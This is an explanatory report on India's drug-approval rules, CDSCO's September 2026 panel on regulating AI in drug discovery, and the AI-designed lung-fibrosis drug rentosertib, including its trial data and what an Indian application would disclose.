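# India's expert panel on regulating AI in drug discovery

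## How India approves a new drug, and where AI enters

The Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), part of the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, is India's national regulator of medicines and medical devices. Its head is the Drugs Controller General of India (DCGI). A company needs the DCGI's permission to test a new compound on people in India or sell it there. In September 2026 the DCGI, Rajeev Singh Raghuvanshi, announced an expert panel on the regulation of AI in drug discovery, which is the work of choosing a biological target and finding or designing a compound that acts on it. Any advice from the panel will have to fit the existing approval system, which covers little of the discovery stage.

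### Who does what

The parent law is the Drugs and Cosmetics Act, 1940, which lets the central government ban or restrict particular products and, after consulting the Drugs Technical Advisory Board, make detailed rules. The New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules, 2019 (the NDCT Rules) cover new medicines. CDSCO's *The New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules, 2019* (2019) makes the DCGI the "Central Licencing Authority" for new drugs and their trials, and allows the DCGI to delegate those powers to other CDSCO officers.

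India's state drug regulators license the manufacture of medicines for sale. An FAQ from CDSCO confirms that a company needs central permission for a new drug before it can get a manufacturing licence from the state. A newsletter on Mondaq describes a case from August 2026 in which manufacturers were selling products containing enclomiphene, a drug that raises testosterone, without central approval. CDSCO wrote to every state drugs controller that enclomiphene counted as a new drug. It told them to find the manufacturers, suspend or cancel their licences and report back.

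CDSCO also takes advice on individual applications from Subject Expert Committees (SECs), which are groups of outside specialists. The NDCT Rules do not name SECs, but rule 100 lets the DCGI, with the central government's approval, form expert committees to evaluate scientific and technical matters. Such a committee may give its recommendations within 60 days of receiving a question. The DCGI makes the decision and does not have to follow the advice.

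### The route for a new compound

The table follows an investigational new drug, the rules' term for a compound that no country has approved for sale. It uses the time limits in force in late 2026.

| Step | Permission | Main evidence | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | None | None | None |
| Small batches for laboratory and animal tests | Notice to CDSCO; permission for some drug classes | Details of the drug and where the company will make it | Start on acknowledgement; 45 working days where permission is necessary |
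| Nonclinical studies | None from CDSCO under the NDCT Rules | Results go into the trial application | None |
| Batches for a clinical trial | Permission, form CT-11 | Details of the drug and where the company will make it | 45 working days |
| Clinical trial, phases 1 to 3 | Permission, form CT-06, and an ethics committee's approval for each site | Chemistry, animal pharmacology and toxicology, trial protocol, results of earlier phases | 90 working days, or 30 for many Indian drugs |
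| Marketing | Permission, form CT-22 (active ingredient) or CT-23 (finished product) | Everything above, with full trial results | 90 working days |
| Manufacture for sale | Licence from the state regulator | CDSCO's marketing permission | None in the NDCT Rules |

Drug discovery needs no permission. A company can search for targets, train models and design molecules on a computer without telling CDSCO, which gets involved when someone makes the substance.

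### Making test quantities: from licence to notice

Until 2026 that first contact was slow. Nobody could lawfully make a new drug, even a small batch for laboratory analysis, without CDSCO's prior permission, which the industry called a test licence. CDSCO had 90 working days (about 18 weeks) to decide on each application. It handled roughly 30,000 to 35,000 a year, according to a ministry statement that Lokmat Times reported.

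The ministry changed this with a notification, G.S.R. 46(E), which The Health Master's *Download New Drugs, FDC, Clinical Trial* dates to 20 January 2026. It took effect 45 days after publication in the official gazette, so in March. A company making a new drug for "analytical and non-clinical testing" now files its application online as a notice, which the rules call prior intimation, and may begin once CDSCO acknowledges it. Roy (2026), in *Health Ministry Reduces Clinical Trial Approval Time from 90 to 45 Days*, quotes the exceptions:

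- sex hormones
- cytotoxic drugs, meaning those that kill cells, as many cancer drugs do
- beta-lactams, the antibiotic family that includes penicillin
- biological products containing live microorganisms
- narcotic and psychotropic drugs

A company must still wait for permission for these. It must also wait if the batch is for use in people rather than in the laboratory, as Chambers' *Amendments to the Clinical Trial Rules* points out. The same notification cut CDSCO's time limit in both cases from 90 working days to 45. On either path, the company may make only small quantities, must follow good manufacturing practice, may not sell the batch, and must record who received what.

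The title of Roy's article is a little misleading here. The clauses Roy quotes halve the time limits in rules 53 and 60, which cover making drugs for trials and tests. Rule 22 covers permission for the trial itself, and its limit remains 90 working days.

None of these changes was about AI. In September 2026 CDSCO's joint drug controller, Ranga Chandrashekhar, said the move to prior notice was part of a search for areas where the regulator could reduce its role without harming quality, Asianet Newsable reported. A second January amendment made a similar change for certain studies comparing a copy of a drug with the original, provided the data were for export. On 3 September the ministry proposed dropping that condition, according to Dentons' *Life Sciences And Healthcare Newsletter* (2026).

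Still, the change probably matters more to companies that design drugs by computer than to most others. They work in cycles in which a model proposes compounds, chemists make them, a laboratory tests them, and the results go back into the model. In principle, an 18-week wait before each new compound would have taken up most of a cycle. The drawback is that CDSCO loses its early look at most classes of drug, because it no longer has to approve anything until the company wants to make material for a trial or start one.

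### What the company must show before a trial

A nonclinical study tests a drug candidate in animals, in cells or by computer rather than in humans. The Second Schedule to the NDCT Rules lists the studies a sponsor (the company or institution behind a trial) should complete before the first human dose, and most of them are done in animals. They include single-dose toxicity studies in mice and rats, a study to find the range of tolerable doses, repeated-dose studies in at least two mammalian species, one of them not a rodent, and laboratory tests for damage to genes. The sponsor also has to check for effects on the heart, the lungs and the nervous system.

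The length of the animal studies depends on how long people will take the drug. For a pill taken for more than 24 weeks, the schedule calls for 24 weeks of dosing in rodents and 36 weeks in the second species. Researchers then use results like these to set the starting dose for the first volunteers.

The schedule allows some flexibility. It describes the toxicology requirements as "general guidance" and lets companies plan studies under international guidelines that aim to use fewer animals. CDSCO's *New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules, 2019* page also lists a March 2023 amendment on additional testing methods, such as those using human stem cells.

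### Trials and marketing

To start a trial, the sponsor files form CT-04 with the nonclinical results, the chemistry of the drug, the trial protocol and the documents that participants will sign. CDSCO then has 90 working days to grant permission, refuse it or point out deficiencies. If CDSCO does not respond in that time, the sponsor has permission by default and may begin after sending CDSCO another form.

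For some drugs the limit is 30 working days. Rule 23 applies it where "the drug is discovered in India", and also where the research and development take place in India and the company proposes to make and sell the drug there. Here too, permission is deemed granted if the regulator does not reply in time. An Indian company with an AI-designed compound would usually qualify, so the regulator would have only about six weeks to read the full nonclinical file.

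Besides CDSCO's permission, a trial needs an ethics committee to approve the protocol for each site. The committee must have at least seven members, including a lay person and a legal expert, and at least half must come from outside the institution. Sponsors used to complain of long waits, and in May 2026 CDSCO advised them to apply to the regulator and the ethics committees at the same time, Business Standard reported. The notice, dated 11 May, is on CDSCO's *Clinical Trial* page.

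The trials run in phases, and CDSCO generally reviews the results of one phase before permitting the next. Phase 1 measures safety and the highest dose that people tolerate. Phase 2 tests for an effect in a fairly narrow group of patients with the disease and helps to set the dose. Phase 3 has to confirm the benefit and is normally the main basis for approval. A drug discovered or developed in India must go through trials there from phase 1 onwards. For a foreign drug, the company submits its phase 1 data, and CDSCO may let it repeat that phase or move on to phase 2.

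To sell the drug, the company files form CT-21 with all of these results. CDSCO again has 90 working days, but under rule 81, which covers marketing permission, the drug is not automatically approved if CDSCO misses the deadline. CDSCO may speed up approval of a drug for a serious disease without adequate treatment by accepting phase 2 data if the effect is remarkable, and may then require further studies after the launch. It may also accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. After approval, the company must keep sending safety reports.

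### What AI does along the way

AI in this field mostly means machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in existing data and uses them to make predictions about new cases. It can help at nearly every step, though its tasks differ greatly from one step to the next.

**Choosing a target.** A target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug is meant to act on. Software can search genetic data and published research for proteins that seem to drive a disease. In early 2020, the British company BenevolentAI used this method to look for COVID-19 treatments. The search pointed to an enzyme that helps viruses enter cells, and then to baricitinib, an arthritis drug already known to block that enzyme. Randomised trials later showed that baricitinib reduced deaths among hospital patients. The trial results, rather than the search, gave regulators grounds to approve the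 new use.

**Predicting a protein's structure.** A drug works by fitting into a protein, so chemists want to know the protein's shape. Finding it by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of the protein's building blocks. Chemists can then look for a pocket where a small molecule might bind. The prediction may be wrong, but a compound designed for a pocket that does not exist will usually fail in the first laboratory test, long before it reaches a patient.

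**Screening and generating molecules.** Screening means ranking compounds that already exist or are at least listed in a catalogue. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on about 2,300 molecules that had been tested for whether they stopped bacteria from growing. They then used the model to rank about 6,000 other compounds. One of the top-ranked compounds, which they named halicin, killed several drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory. A generative model proposes structures that nobody has made. A chemist might ask for a molecule that binds to one enzyme, leaves a similar one alone and dissolves in water, and get back a few hundred candidates, which someone must then make and test.

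**Predicting toxicity.** Many promising compounds block hERG, a channel in heart muscle, and can cause a dangerous irregular heartbeat. A model trained on earlier compounds can estimate that risk from the structure alone, so chemists can drop the worst candidates before making them. Indian rules already leave some room for such reasoning. The Second Schedule calls for animal cancer studies where the relationship between a compound's structure and its activity "suggests carcinogenic risk". Under that clause, a prediction can only add a test, and using one to remove a test would be a much bigger step.

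**Selecting trial patients.** A hospital can use software to search its records for people who meet a trial's entry criteria. A sponsor can also use a model to predict which patients will get worse quickly and enrol them, because a drug's effect shows up sooner in them. The second use changes who is in the trial, and so how well its result applies to other people with the disease.

These uses differ greatly for the regulator. If a company uses a model to pick a target and the target is poor, the company loses money and the drug probably fails in phase 2, but CDSCO can judge the compound without knowing about the model. CDSCO is relying on the model too when a company offers its output as a reason to skip a toxicity study or uses it to decide who enters a trial.

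### Whether CDSCO must know how a molecule was found

Under the application requirements, a sponsor need not tell CDSCO whether AI helped discover a drug. CDSCO approves a product and the trials of that product. The annexure to the trial application, reproduced in The Health Master's *Form CT 4* (2021), has spaces for the drug's name, therapeutic class, dosage form, composition and indications, and for details of the trial site. The Second Schedule lists more data, from molecular weight and impurities to animal toxicology, trial results and draft labels. Neither has an entry for the method of discovery, so a sponsor would file the same papers whether its chemists found a compound by luck or its software generated it.

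A few provisions come close to covering AI. Sponsors must describe any special studies of how the drug acts in the body, but a company can work out that mechanism regardless of how it found the compound. For studies of a drug's intended effect, the schedule prefers "new technologies and methodologies" that follow sound scientific principles. A company could cite that line to support using a computer model, but it would be weak grounds for leaving out an animal study.

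The place of discovery is the only fact about a drug's discovery that changes the application. A drug discovered in India gets the 30-day limit and must begin its human trials there. The definitions in the NDCT Rules do not cover the phrase "discovered in India". That probably caused little trouble when discovery happened in a laboratory, but the place of discovery is less clear if a team in Hyderabad uses an American company's model on servers in Singapore. The alternative test in rule 23, based on where the drug is developed and manufactured, would settle many such cases, but not all.

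The sponsor's responsibility for trial injuries is also the same whether a chemist or a program designed the molecule. If an adverse effect of the trial drug harms a participant, the rules treat the injury as related to the trial and require the sponsor to pay compensation.

However, rule 22 lets CDSCO make "such further enquiry" as it considers necessary before it allows a trial, and the Second Schedule lets it demand additional information depending on the nature of the drug and the disease. It may also reject data of doubtful integrity. So if a sponsor's case for safety relied on a model, CDSCO could already ask what data went into the model and how often its predictions had been right. But the rules don't set a standard for judging the answers or tell sponsors which questions to expect. To find out what CDSCO will ask, a sponsor can request a pre-submission meeting under rule 98, for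 a fee.

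## What CDSCO announced in September 2026

Raghuvanshi announced the panel in New Delhi on 18 September 2026, at the 8th Pharma and Lifesciences Summit of the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII), a business association. The government's Department of Pharmaceuticals was a partner in the event, according to Webindia123's *Indias pharma sector poised to move from manufacturing strength to global innovation* (2026). Almost everything public about the panel comes from one Business Standard story published that evening, Koul's *CDSCO forms expert panel to regulate AI use in drug discovery*.

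Raghuvanshi said CDSCO had created an expert committee, which includes AI experts, to discuss how to evaluate, approve and regulate AI in drug discovery. The words "evaluate, approve and regulate" are Koul's paraphrase and may not be Raghuvanshi's own. Koul's only direct quote on the subject is about AI in healthcare generally, which Raghuvanshi said was "being discussed by all agencies globally".

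Raghuvanshi gave no timeline or terms of reference. Koul's story also doesn't give the panel's chair, its size or the date CDSCO set it up. A long report on the same summit by the news agency ANI, carried by Asianet Newsable, doesn't mention the panel.

There had been a hint in July, when the health minister, J P Nadda, told a conference of drug regulators that AI-assisted drug development was among the fields India's regulatory framework must keep up with (Express Pharma, *India to build future-ready drug regulatory framework to accelerate healthcare innovation*, 2026). Raghuvanshi told the same conference that CDSCO was piloting AI in its own work. That project is separate from the expert panel, but the two are easy to confuse, and he also mentioned the pilot at the CII summit.

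By early December 2026, the press had reported no order setting up the panel, no list of members, no meeting and no draft. CDSCO may have posted a notice that the press missed. Dentons' 23 November round-up of September's regulatory changes did not include the panel among its key takeaways. This is weak evidence either way, since law firms' newsletters mostly cover published orders and notifications.

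The government has disclosed much more about a panel that the Department of Pharmaceuticals set up in October to review the code on drug marketing. Koul (2026), in *Centre forms 3-member panel to review pharma marketing code, enforcement*, reported the date of the order (22 October), the three members, the terms of reference and a deadline of two months from the first meeting. None of these details are public for the AI panel. Still, a formal start guarantees little. An association of medical sales representatives complained in 2024 that "no one has any clue" what an earlier government committee on the same marketing code had done.

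### Tool, molecule or evidence

Regulating AI in drug discovery could mean at least three things. Suppose a start-up in Bengaluru uses a generative model to design a kidney drug. Its application for a phase 1 trial includes a second model's prediction that the compound will not disturb the heart's rhythm. CDSCO could regulate the model that designed the compound, the compound itself, or the use of the second model's prediction as evidence.

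The most literal way to "approve AI" is to regulate the tool. CDSCO would examine the design model, and a company might need approval before using it. This would be hard to run because developers update their models often, many models have uses far outside medicine, and many run on servers abroad. CDSCO's legal powers are also poorly suited to it. Software counts as a medical device in India if it has a medical purpose, but a program that suggests molecules to a chemist does not diagnose or treat anyone. A compulsory licence for such programs would probably require Parliament to amend the Drugs and Cosmetics Act.

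The safety gain for patients would be small, because most of a poor model's compounds fail in the laboratory. Misuse is a better argument for controlling tools. In 2022 researchers at an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, reported that after they reversed the toxicity setting of their own drug design model, it generated about 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours. But such misuse is more a problem for chemical weapons control than for drug approval, and nothing in Koul's story suggests that the panel is considering it.

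Regulating the molecule would mean special requirements for drugs that AI helped to find, such as an entry on the application form or extra toxicity studies. This would be legally easier, since the ministry could amend the forms and schedules of the NDCT Rules. The scientific case is weak, because a compound has the same effects on the body however it was discovered. Past experience may be a poorer guide to the toxicity of some AI-generated compounds, because their structures are unlike anything toxicologists have seen, but then the extra tests should apply to all unfamiliar compounds, including those designed by people. CDSCO would also have to decide how much use of AI makes a drug an "AI drug", when many companies use some machine learning.

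If the panel's subject is evidence, CDSCO would look at the heart prediction. It would ask what data went into the model, how well the model did on similar compounds, and whether the company could use the prediction to shorten or skip a study. This is the closest of the three to CDSCO's present work, and the panel could supply the standard that rule 22 lacks.

The word "discovery" is a problem for this reading, because the regulator has almost no part in that stage. To be of much use, the panel would probably also have to cover nonclinical studies and trials, where companies do submit model outputs. Koul's story leaves open whether it will, and the terms of reference would settle the question.

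### The promise to free research from permissions

At the same summit, Raghuvanshi said, "Freeing up R&D from any permissions from the regulators is a big change," referring to reforms such as the January amendment on test licences. This was an overstatement, because companies still need a licence for some classes of drug. He had made a similar claim in August, when he told another industry meeting that companies "don't need to come to the regulator" until the first human test, according to Financial Express' *Regulatory easing to open the generic drug floodgates* (2026).

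On the same day, the head of CDSCO praised the removal of controls on research and announced a panel on regulating AI in research. Whether the two conflict depends on what the panel proposes.

A compulsory licence for discovery tools would conflict directly with the reform, because it would add a control at an earlier point than the one the ministry has just removed. In August, Raghuvanshi defended dropping prior approval for about half of bioequivalence studies, which compare a copy of a drug with the original, on the ground that there was "no value addition by the regulator" in many such permissions. By that standard, it's hard to see what value CDSCO would add by licensing a model when a laboratory will test its suggestions anyway.

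Judging AI output as evidence is compatible with the reform. CDSCO would review the output when a company applies to test its drug in people, which is when Raghuvanshi says the regulator should get involved. The reform makes this review more important, because CDSCO now gets its first close look at most new compounds in the trial application. Raghuvanshi also does not seem to regard all regulation as a burden. In the August speech, he argued that products that pass through a robust system get into foreign markets more easily.

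Some proposals would fall in between. Requiring extra studies for AI-designed compounds would make a method that the government wants to encourage more expensive, though developers would not need permission to use it. CDSCO could also offer to assess a tool at its developer's request, without making approval mandatory, so that later applicants could rely on the result.

### From advice to rules

The panel can only advise, and it isn't clear what power Raghuvanshi used to form it. The 60-day period for recommendations applies if he used rule 100 of the NDCT Rules, but not if he simply convened a group of advisers.

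CDSCO could act on the panel's advice most quickly by publishing guidance, as it did for medical device software shortly before the summit. Guidance can set out what reviewers expect to see, but it doesn't have the force of a rule.

Changing the NDCT Rules takes longer and involves the Drugs Technical Advisory Board (DTAB), the statutory body that advises the central and state governments on technical questions under the Act. The Director General of Health Services chairs it. CDSCO's *DTAB-DCC Division* page describes how its advice becomes law:

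1. The board considers the proposal, sometimes after a sub-committee has reported on it, and makes a recommendation.
2. CDSCO starts work on the amendment with the health ministry.
3. The ministry publishes a draft in the official gazette, and CDSCO goes through the comments and objections.
4. The ministry publishes the final rule.

The wait for a board meeting can be long. The by-laws require only one meeting a year, with 35 clear days' notice, or 15 for urgent business. The board met four times between May 2023 and April 2025, roughly seven to eight months apart.

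After that, the process can move fairly fast. The test licence reform began with a DTAB recommendation. A draft followed in September 2025, with 30 days for comments, then a final rule in January 2026 that took effect around early March (Koul, 2026, *Centre halves review period for applications to conduct new drug trials*). Going from draft to working rule took about six months, but this change cut paperwork for both the industry and CDSCO. A rule requiring more evidence from companies would probably draw more objections.

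The government can act faster under section 26A of the Act, which lets it restrict particular products. In August 2026 it used this power, on the advice of an expert committee and DTAB, to bar a combination of two cold medicines for children under four. Dentons reports that the new label warning became compulsory on the day of publication. The government could use the same power against a dangerous AI-designed drug, but the power does not help set a general standard for evidence.

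No other part of government seems likely to write these rules. India has no general AI law, and the national AI governance guidelines its electronics and IT ministry published in November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and sector regulators. For medicines, those regulators are the health ministry and CDSCO. In February 2026 the health ministry launched the Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India, which Mondaq's *Checking the Pulse* (2026) describes as an initiative for responsible adoption.

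### What happened to an earlier committee's advice

The best-documented precedent is a 2013 committee led by the pharmacologist Ranjit Roy Chaudhury. In May 2012, a parliamentary committee had published a scathing report on CDSCO that gave examples of conflicts of interest and a lack of transparency. The health ministry responded by setting up two expert committees. Chaudhury's covered new drugs and clinical trials, and the other, led by C.K. Kokate, covered fixed-dose combinations (products that contain two or more drugs).

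Outsiders could follow Chaudhury's committee from the start. CPHI Online's *Govt forms panels to frame guidelines & SOPs* lists all seven members, who included three professors of pharmacology, a law professor and a health campaigner. Under its long and specific terms of reference, the committee had to say, among other things, when a drug approved abroad could skip Indian trials, how to accredit trial sites and investigators, and how CDSCO should choose its outside experts. The DCGI also asked the public for comments by 7 April 2013, as Gaffney and Zornoza (2013) reported in *Two New Indian Advisory Committees to Generate New Guidelines for Clinical Trials*.

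The committee finished in July 2013, about four months after news of its formation. In December, the health minister told Parliament that the detailed recommendations and the government's decisions on how to act on them were on CDSCO's website, according to the Lok Sabha's *Committee on Approval of Drugs* (2013).

*Regulatory developments in the conduct of clinical trials in India* (Roy Chaudhury and Mehta, 2016) compared the advice with what CDSCO did. The table shows some of its findings.

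| Recommendation | What had happened by early 2016 | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 12 advisory committees with one technical review committee, supported by a roster of experts | The 12 became Subject Expert Committees, with members drawn at random from a pool and a technical committee above them | CDSCO orders |
| Accredit trial sites, investigators and ethics committees | Standards still in preparation | No legal ban on trials without accreditation |
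| Consider ethnic differences in how people respond to a drug | Subject Expert Committees had to do so | CDSCO order, July 2014 |
| Pay no compensation for injuries unrelated to the trial | A sponsor's duty to provide free care ended once an injury proved unrelated | Rule amendment, December 2014 |
| Record consent on video for vulnerable participants | CDSCO required it for everyone, then limited it to vulnerable participants in trials of new compounds | CDSCO order, then rule amendment, July 2015 |

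Chaudhury was assessing his own committee's results, so the article's praise for CDSCO needs some discounting. Its account of what remained undone is more informative. The committee's central recommendation was accreditation. According to the summary of the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Report of the Prof. Ranjit Roy Chaudhury Expert Committee* (2013), the DCGI would accept only trials in which the centre, the investigator and the ethics committee were all accredited. More than two years later, this was still not required.

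CDSCO acted mostly through executive orders, which can be issued and reversed quickly. It limited each investigator to three trials at a time and later lifted the limit. Its order on video recording went further than the committee had advised, and after the industry protested, the ministry scaled it back to roughly what the committee had recommended. Roy Chaudhury and Mehta thought the orders would carry more weight if the government rewrote them as legislation and revised rules.

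The ministry issued the NDCT Rules in March 2019, five years and eight months after the report. The rules include the formal pre-submission meetings that CDSCO had proposed during its reforms, but not the Subject Expert Committees, which grew out of the committee's best-known structural proposal.

The committee also had help from India's Supreme Court, which was hearing a case about unethical trials. In late 2013 the court ordered stricter controls, several of which overlapped with the committee's advice. It is impossible to say how much CDSCO would have done without the court. No comparable scandal or lawsuit is pushing CDSCO to act on AI in drug discovery.

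At the 2013 pace, a panel formed in September 2026 would report in early 2027, CDSCO would issue its main orders in early 2028, and the first rule amendments would follow that summer. Some advice takes far longer to act on. In 2015 an expert committee led by Kokate flagged a group of fixed-dose combinations as irrational, meaning they lacked good medical justification. In 2026 a DTAB sub-committee was still due to reassess 29 of them, according to Medical Dialogues' *DTAB Sub-Panel to Reassess 29 'Irrational' FDCs Flagged by Kokate Committee*. A delay like that would be worse for AI, because the models the panel is discussing now will be long out of date by 2028. Guidance is therefore better suited to technical matters, because CDSCO can revise it by itself. The ministry could reserve rule changes for lasting duties, such as telling CDSCO when an application relies on a model.

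## Rentosertib: what a regulator sees of a drug designed with AI

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Most patients are over 60, and half die within two to three years without treatment. Two older drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the scarring but do not reverse it. Insilico Medicine, a company listed in Hong Kong, used AI both to choose rentosertib's target and to design the molecule. It has published the process in some detail, so we can compare what the AI did with what an Indian application would disclose.

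### Choosing the target

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the work up to the first human trials. Many of the researchers work for Insilico. They began by giving PandaOmics, the company's software for finding targets, measurements of gene activity and other molecular data from patients' lung tissue. The software combined these with maps of how proteins interact and with the text of scientific papers, grant applications and trial records. It then scored each gene by several separate methods. One score, for example, reflected the gene's activity in diseased tissue, and another its closeness to disease genes in the protein network.

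The researchers also set filters, deciding what kind of target they wanted before the software ranked the candidates. They restricted the list to kinases, which are enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and favoured little-studied ones that a small molecule could reach. The software ranked a kinase called TNIK first among the top five.

To test the method, the company trained its models on data from before a certain date and checked whether they could predict which targets the drug industry took up afterwards. This is a reasonable test of whether the software can anticipate the industry's interest, but a weaker test of whether the targets work, since most targets that interest the industry never lead to a drug.

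Ren and colleagues cite earlier work that tied TNIK to several pathways behind fibrosis, including an experiment in which another TNIK blocker reduced a scarring-related change in lung cancer cells. They claim only that nobody had studied TNIK as a target for this particular disease. In a statement from Insilico Medicine (2026), Zuojun Xu, who leads rentosertib's phase 3 trial, went too far by saying that TNIK "had never previously been linked to fibrosis".

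### Designing the molecule

The researchers then used a second program, Chemistry42, to design a compound that would block TNIK. Other scientists had already worked out the enzyme's structure by X-ray. Insilico's team chose the pocket where TNIK binds ATP, its fuel, which is the usual place to block a kinase. They required the molecule to form a hydrogen bond at one point in the pocket and favoured structures that also filled a cavity behind it. That cavity varies more between kinases, so a molecule that fits it is less likely to block other kinases.

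Thirty generative models proposed structures in parallel. The program scored the structures and shared the scores among the models, so each could build on the others' results. Chemists picked compounds that looked new, practical to make and suitable as drugs, then made and tested them.

The first compounds bound TNIK strongly but would have made poor medicines. Liver preparations broke them down quickly, they interfered with enzymes that clear other drugs from the body, and they hardly dissolved in water. Further rounds of design and testing reduced these problems enough to produce rentosertib, then known as INS018_055. Insilico says it went from searching for a target to this candidate in about 18 months.

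### Tests in cells, animals and volunteers

From this point, the evidence looks like that for any other drug. Of the 430 kinases tested, the compound inhibited TNIK the most. In lung cells from three patients and three healthy donors, it blocked ordinary connective-tissue cells from turning into scar-forming ones.

The researchers then gave mice bleomycin, a cancer drug that scars the lungs, and started treatment a week later. The scarred area was more than 50% smaller than in untreated mice at the lowest dose and more than 75% smaller at the two higher doses. The drug worked about as well as nintedanib. An inhaled version improved lung function in rats, and other experiments showed less scarring in the kidney and skin. Ren and colleagues note that earlier targets for this lung disease failed to produce effective treatments, so success in mice was only modest evidence that the drug would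 help people.

Human testing began in Australia with a single tiny dose of 100 micrograms. A phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers followed in New Zealand, and then another phase 1 trial in China. Blood levels peaked within about one to two hours when the drug was taken on an empty stomach, and the drug did not build up over a week of daily doses. Adverse events were mostly mild.

### The phase 2a trial

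Insilico published the first results in patients in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. The trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received which. The primary endpoint was safety, measured as the share of patients with at least one adverse event after treatment began. The table's figures come from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

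| Group | Patients | At least one adverse event | Patients with serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The investigators called the drug safe and well tolerated, and said that serious events related to treatment were rare and similar across groups. Serious events from any cause occurred in seven of 18 patients on the top dose and three of 17 on placebo, a difference that could be chance. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction, four of them while also taking nintedanib. Both findings deserve attention in a larger trial. Twelve of the 18 patients on the top dose (67%) completed the course, compared with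 88% on placebo.

The result that made headlines was a secondary outcome, the change in forced vital capacity (FVC). FVC is the most air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, and it falls as the lungs scar. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml on the top dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml on placebo (95% confidence interval for the change −116.1 to +75.6).

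The difference between the groups is 98.4 + 20.3 = 118.7 ml. The margins of error are about 87.5 ml for the top dose and 95.9 ml for placebo. For two independent groups, the margin on the difference is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 ml

That puts the true difference anywhere between about −11 ml and +249 ml. This range is approximate, and the investigators' own statistical model could give a somewhat different one. On this estimate, the trial's results are compatible with a large benefit and, barely, with no benefit.

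The range is so wide because the groups are small. FVC depends partly on how hard a patient blows, so readings vary, and in a group of 17 or 18 a few unusual patients can move the average a lot. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* reported that Insilico's first announcement, in November 2024, put the decline on placebo at 62.3 ml. The published figure was 20.3 ml. The top-dose figure didn't change, so the gap between the groups shrank by about a quarter, from 160.7 ml to 118.7 ml. The reason for the revision isn't clear, but in a group of 17, different readings for two or three patients would be enough to explain it.

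The investigators acknowledged that the groups were small, the follow-up was short, and every patient lived in China. Results on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

### A failed candidate, and the phase 3 trial

An early signal can mean little, as the drug REC-994 shows. The American company Recursion, which uses machine learning to compare images of cells, picked it as a treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease of blood vessels in the brain. In September 2024 Recursion reported that the drug was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025).

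The one hopeful sign was that lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose, compared with 28% on placebo, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs' survey *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025, saying that longer follow-up had not confirmed the trend.

The equivalent test for rentosertib has only just started. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a placebo-controlled trial with 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. It will run at 47 centres in China, and its main measure is the yearly decline in FVC, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. If Insilico splits the patients evenly and readings vary as much as in phase 2a, the margin of error on the difference between groups would fall from about 130 ml to about 43 ml, and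 an effect as large as the one in phase 2a would be clear.

Insilico announced the first dose on 9 September 2026, nine days before the head of CDSCO announced the panel. The company called this the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Whether it was the first depends on the definition, since IntuitionLabs lists an AI-engineered asthma antibody from Generate:Biomedicines that entered phase 3 in December 2025. Xu expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well, which means 2029 or 2030.

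### What an Indian application would contain

If Insilico wanted to run part of its phase 3 trial in India, it would apply through the ordinary route for a new drug. The application forms have no field for how the drug was discovered. The table sorts the facts above by whether CDSCO would see them.

| Fact about rentosertib | In the application? |
|---|---|
| Chemical structure, impurities, manufacture | Yes |
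| Measured effect on TNIK and other kinases | Yes, as pharmacology |
| Effects on scarring in mice and rats | Yes |
| Animal toxicity studies | Yes |
| Phase 1 and 2a results, including the liver problems | Yes |
| Predicted fit of the molecule in TNIK's pocket | Perhaps, to help explain how it works |
| Data and filters behind the target ranking | No |
| The other four top-ranked targets | No |
| The 30 generative models and their training data | No |
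| Rejected early compounds | No |

It's hard to see how most of the missing facts would help a reviewer. The main safety question about rentosertib is whether it damages the liver, especially in patients who also take nintedanib. Blood tests in a bigger trial can answer that, unlike the training data of a generative model. Everyone in the phase 2a trial lived in China, so CDSCO would also want to know whether the drug works in Indian patients, as it would for any foreign drug.

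The predicted fit is a borderline case. Ren and colleagues used a computer to predict how rentosertib sits in the pocket, and that prediction might well appear in an application. But they also measured how tightly the compound binds TNIK. That measurement would stand even if the prediction were wrong, so a reviewer would have little need to examine the software.

Insilico says it uses another of its AI platforms, inClinico, to "predict and improve" the outcomes of rentosertib's trials. The company does not explain in its statement what was improved. If the software influenced which patients could enrol, an Indian reviewer would see the entry criteria in the protocol but would not learn where they came from.

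### Do human trials make the method irrelevant?

The table supports the argument that AI-designed drugs need no special rules because human trials already test the product. A randomised trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not, and the comparison is equally valid however the molecule was found. Insilico's researchers accept this standard, writing in *AI Meets IPF*, a post about the phase 2a trial, that none of their gains in speed matter if the drugs can't prove safe and effective in phases 1 to 3.

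I think the argument is mostly right, but it has limits.

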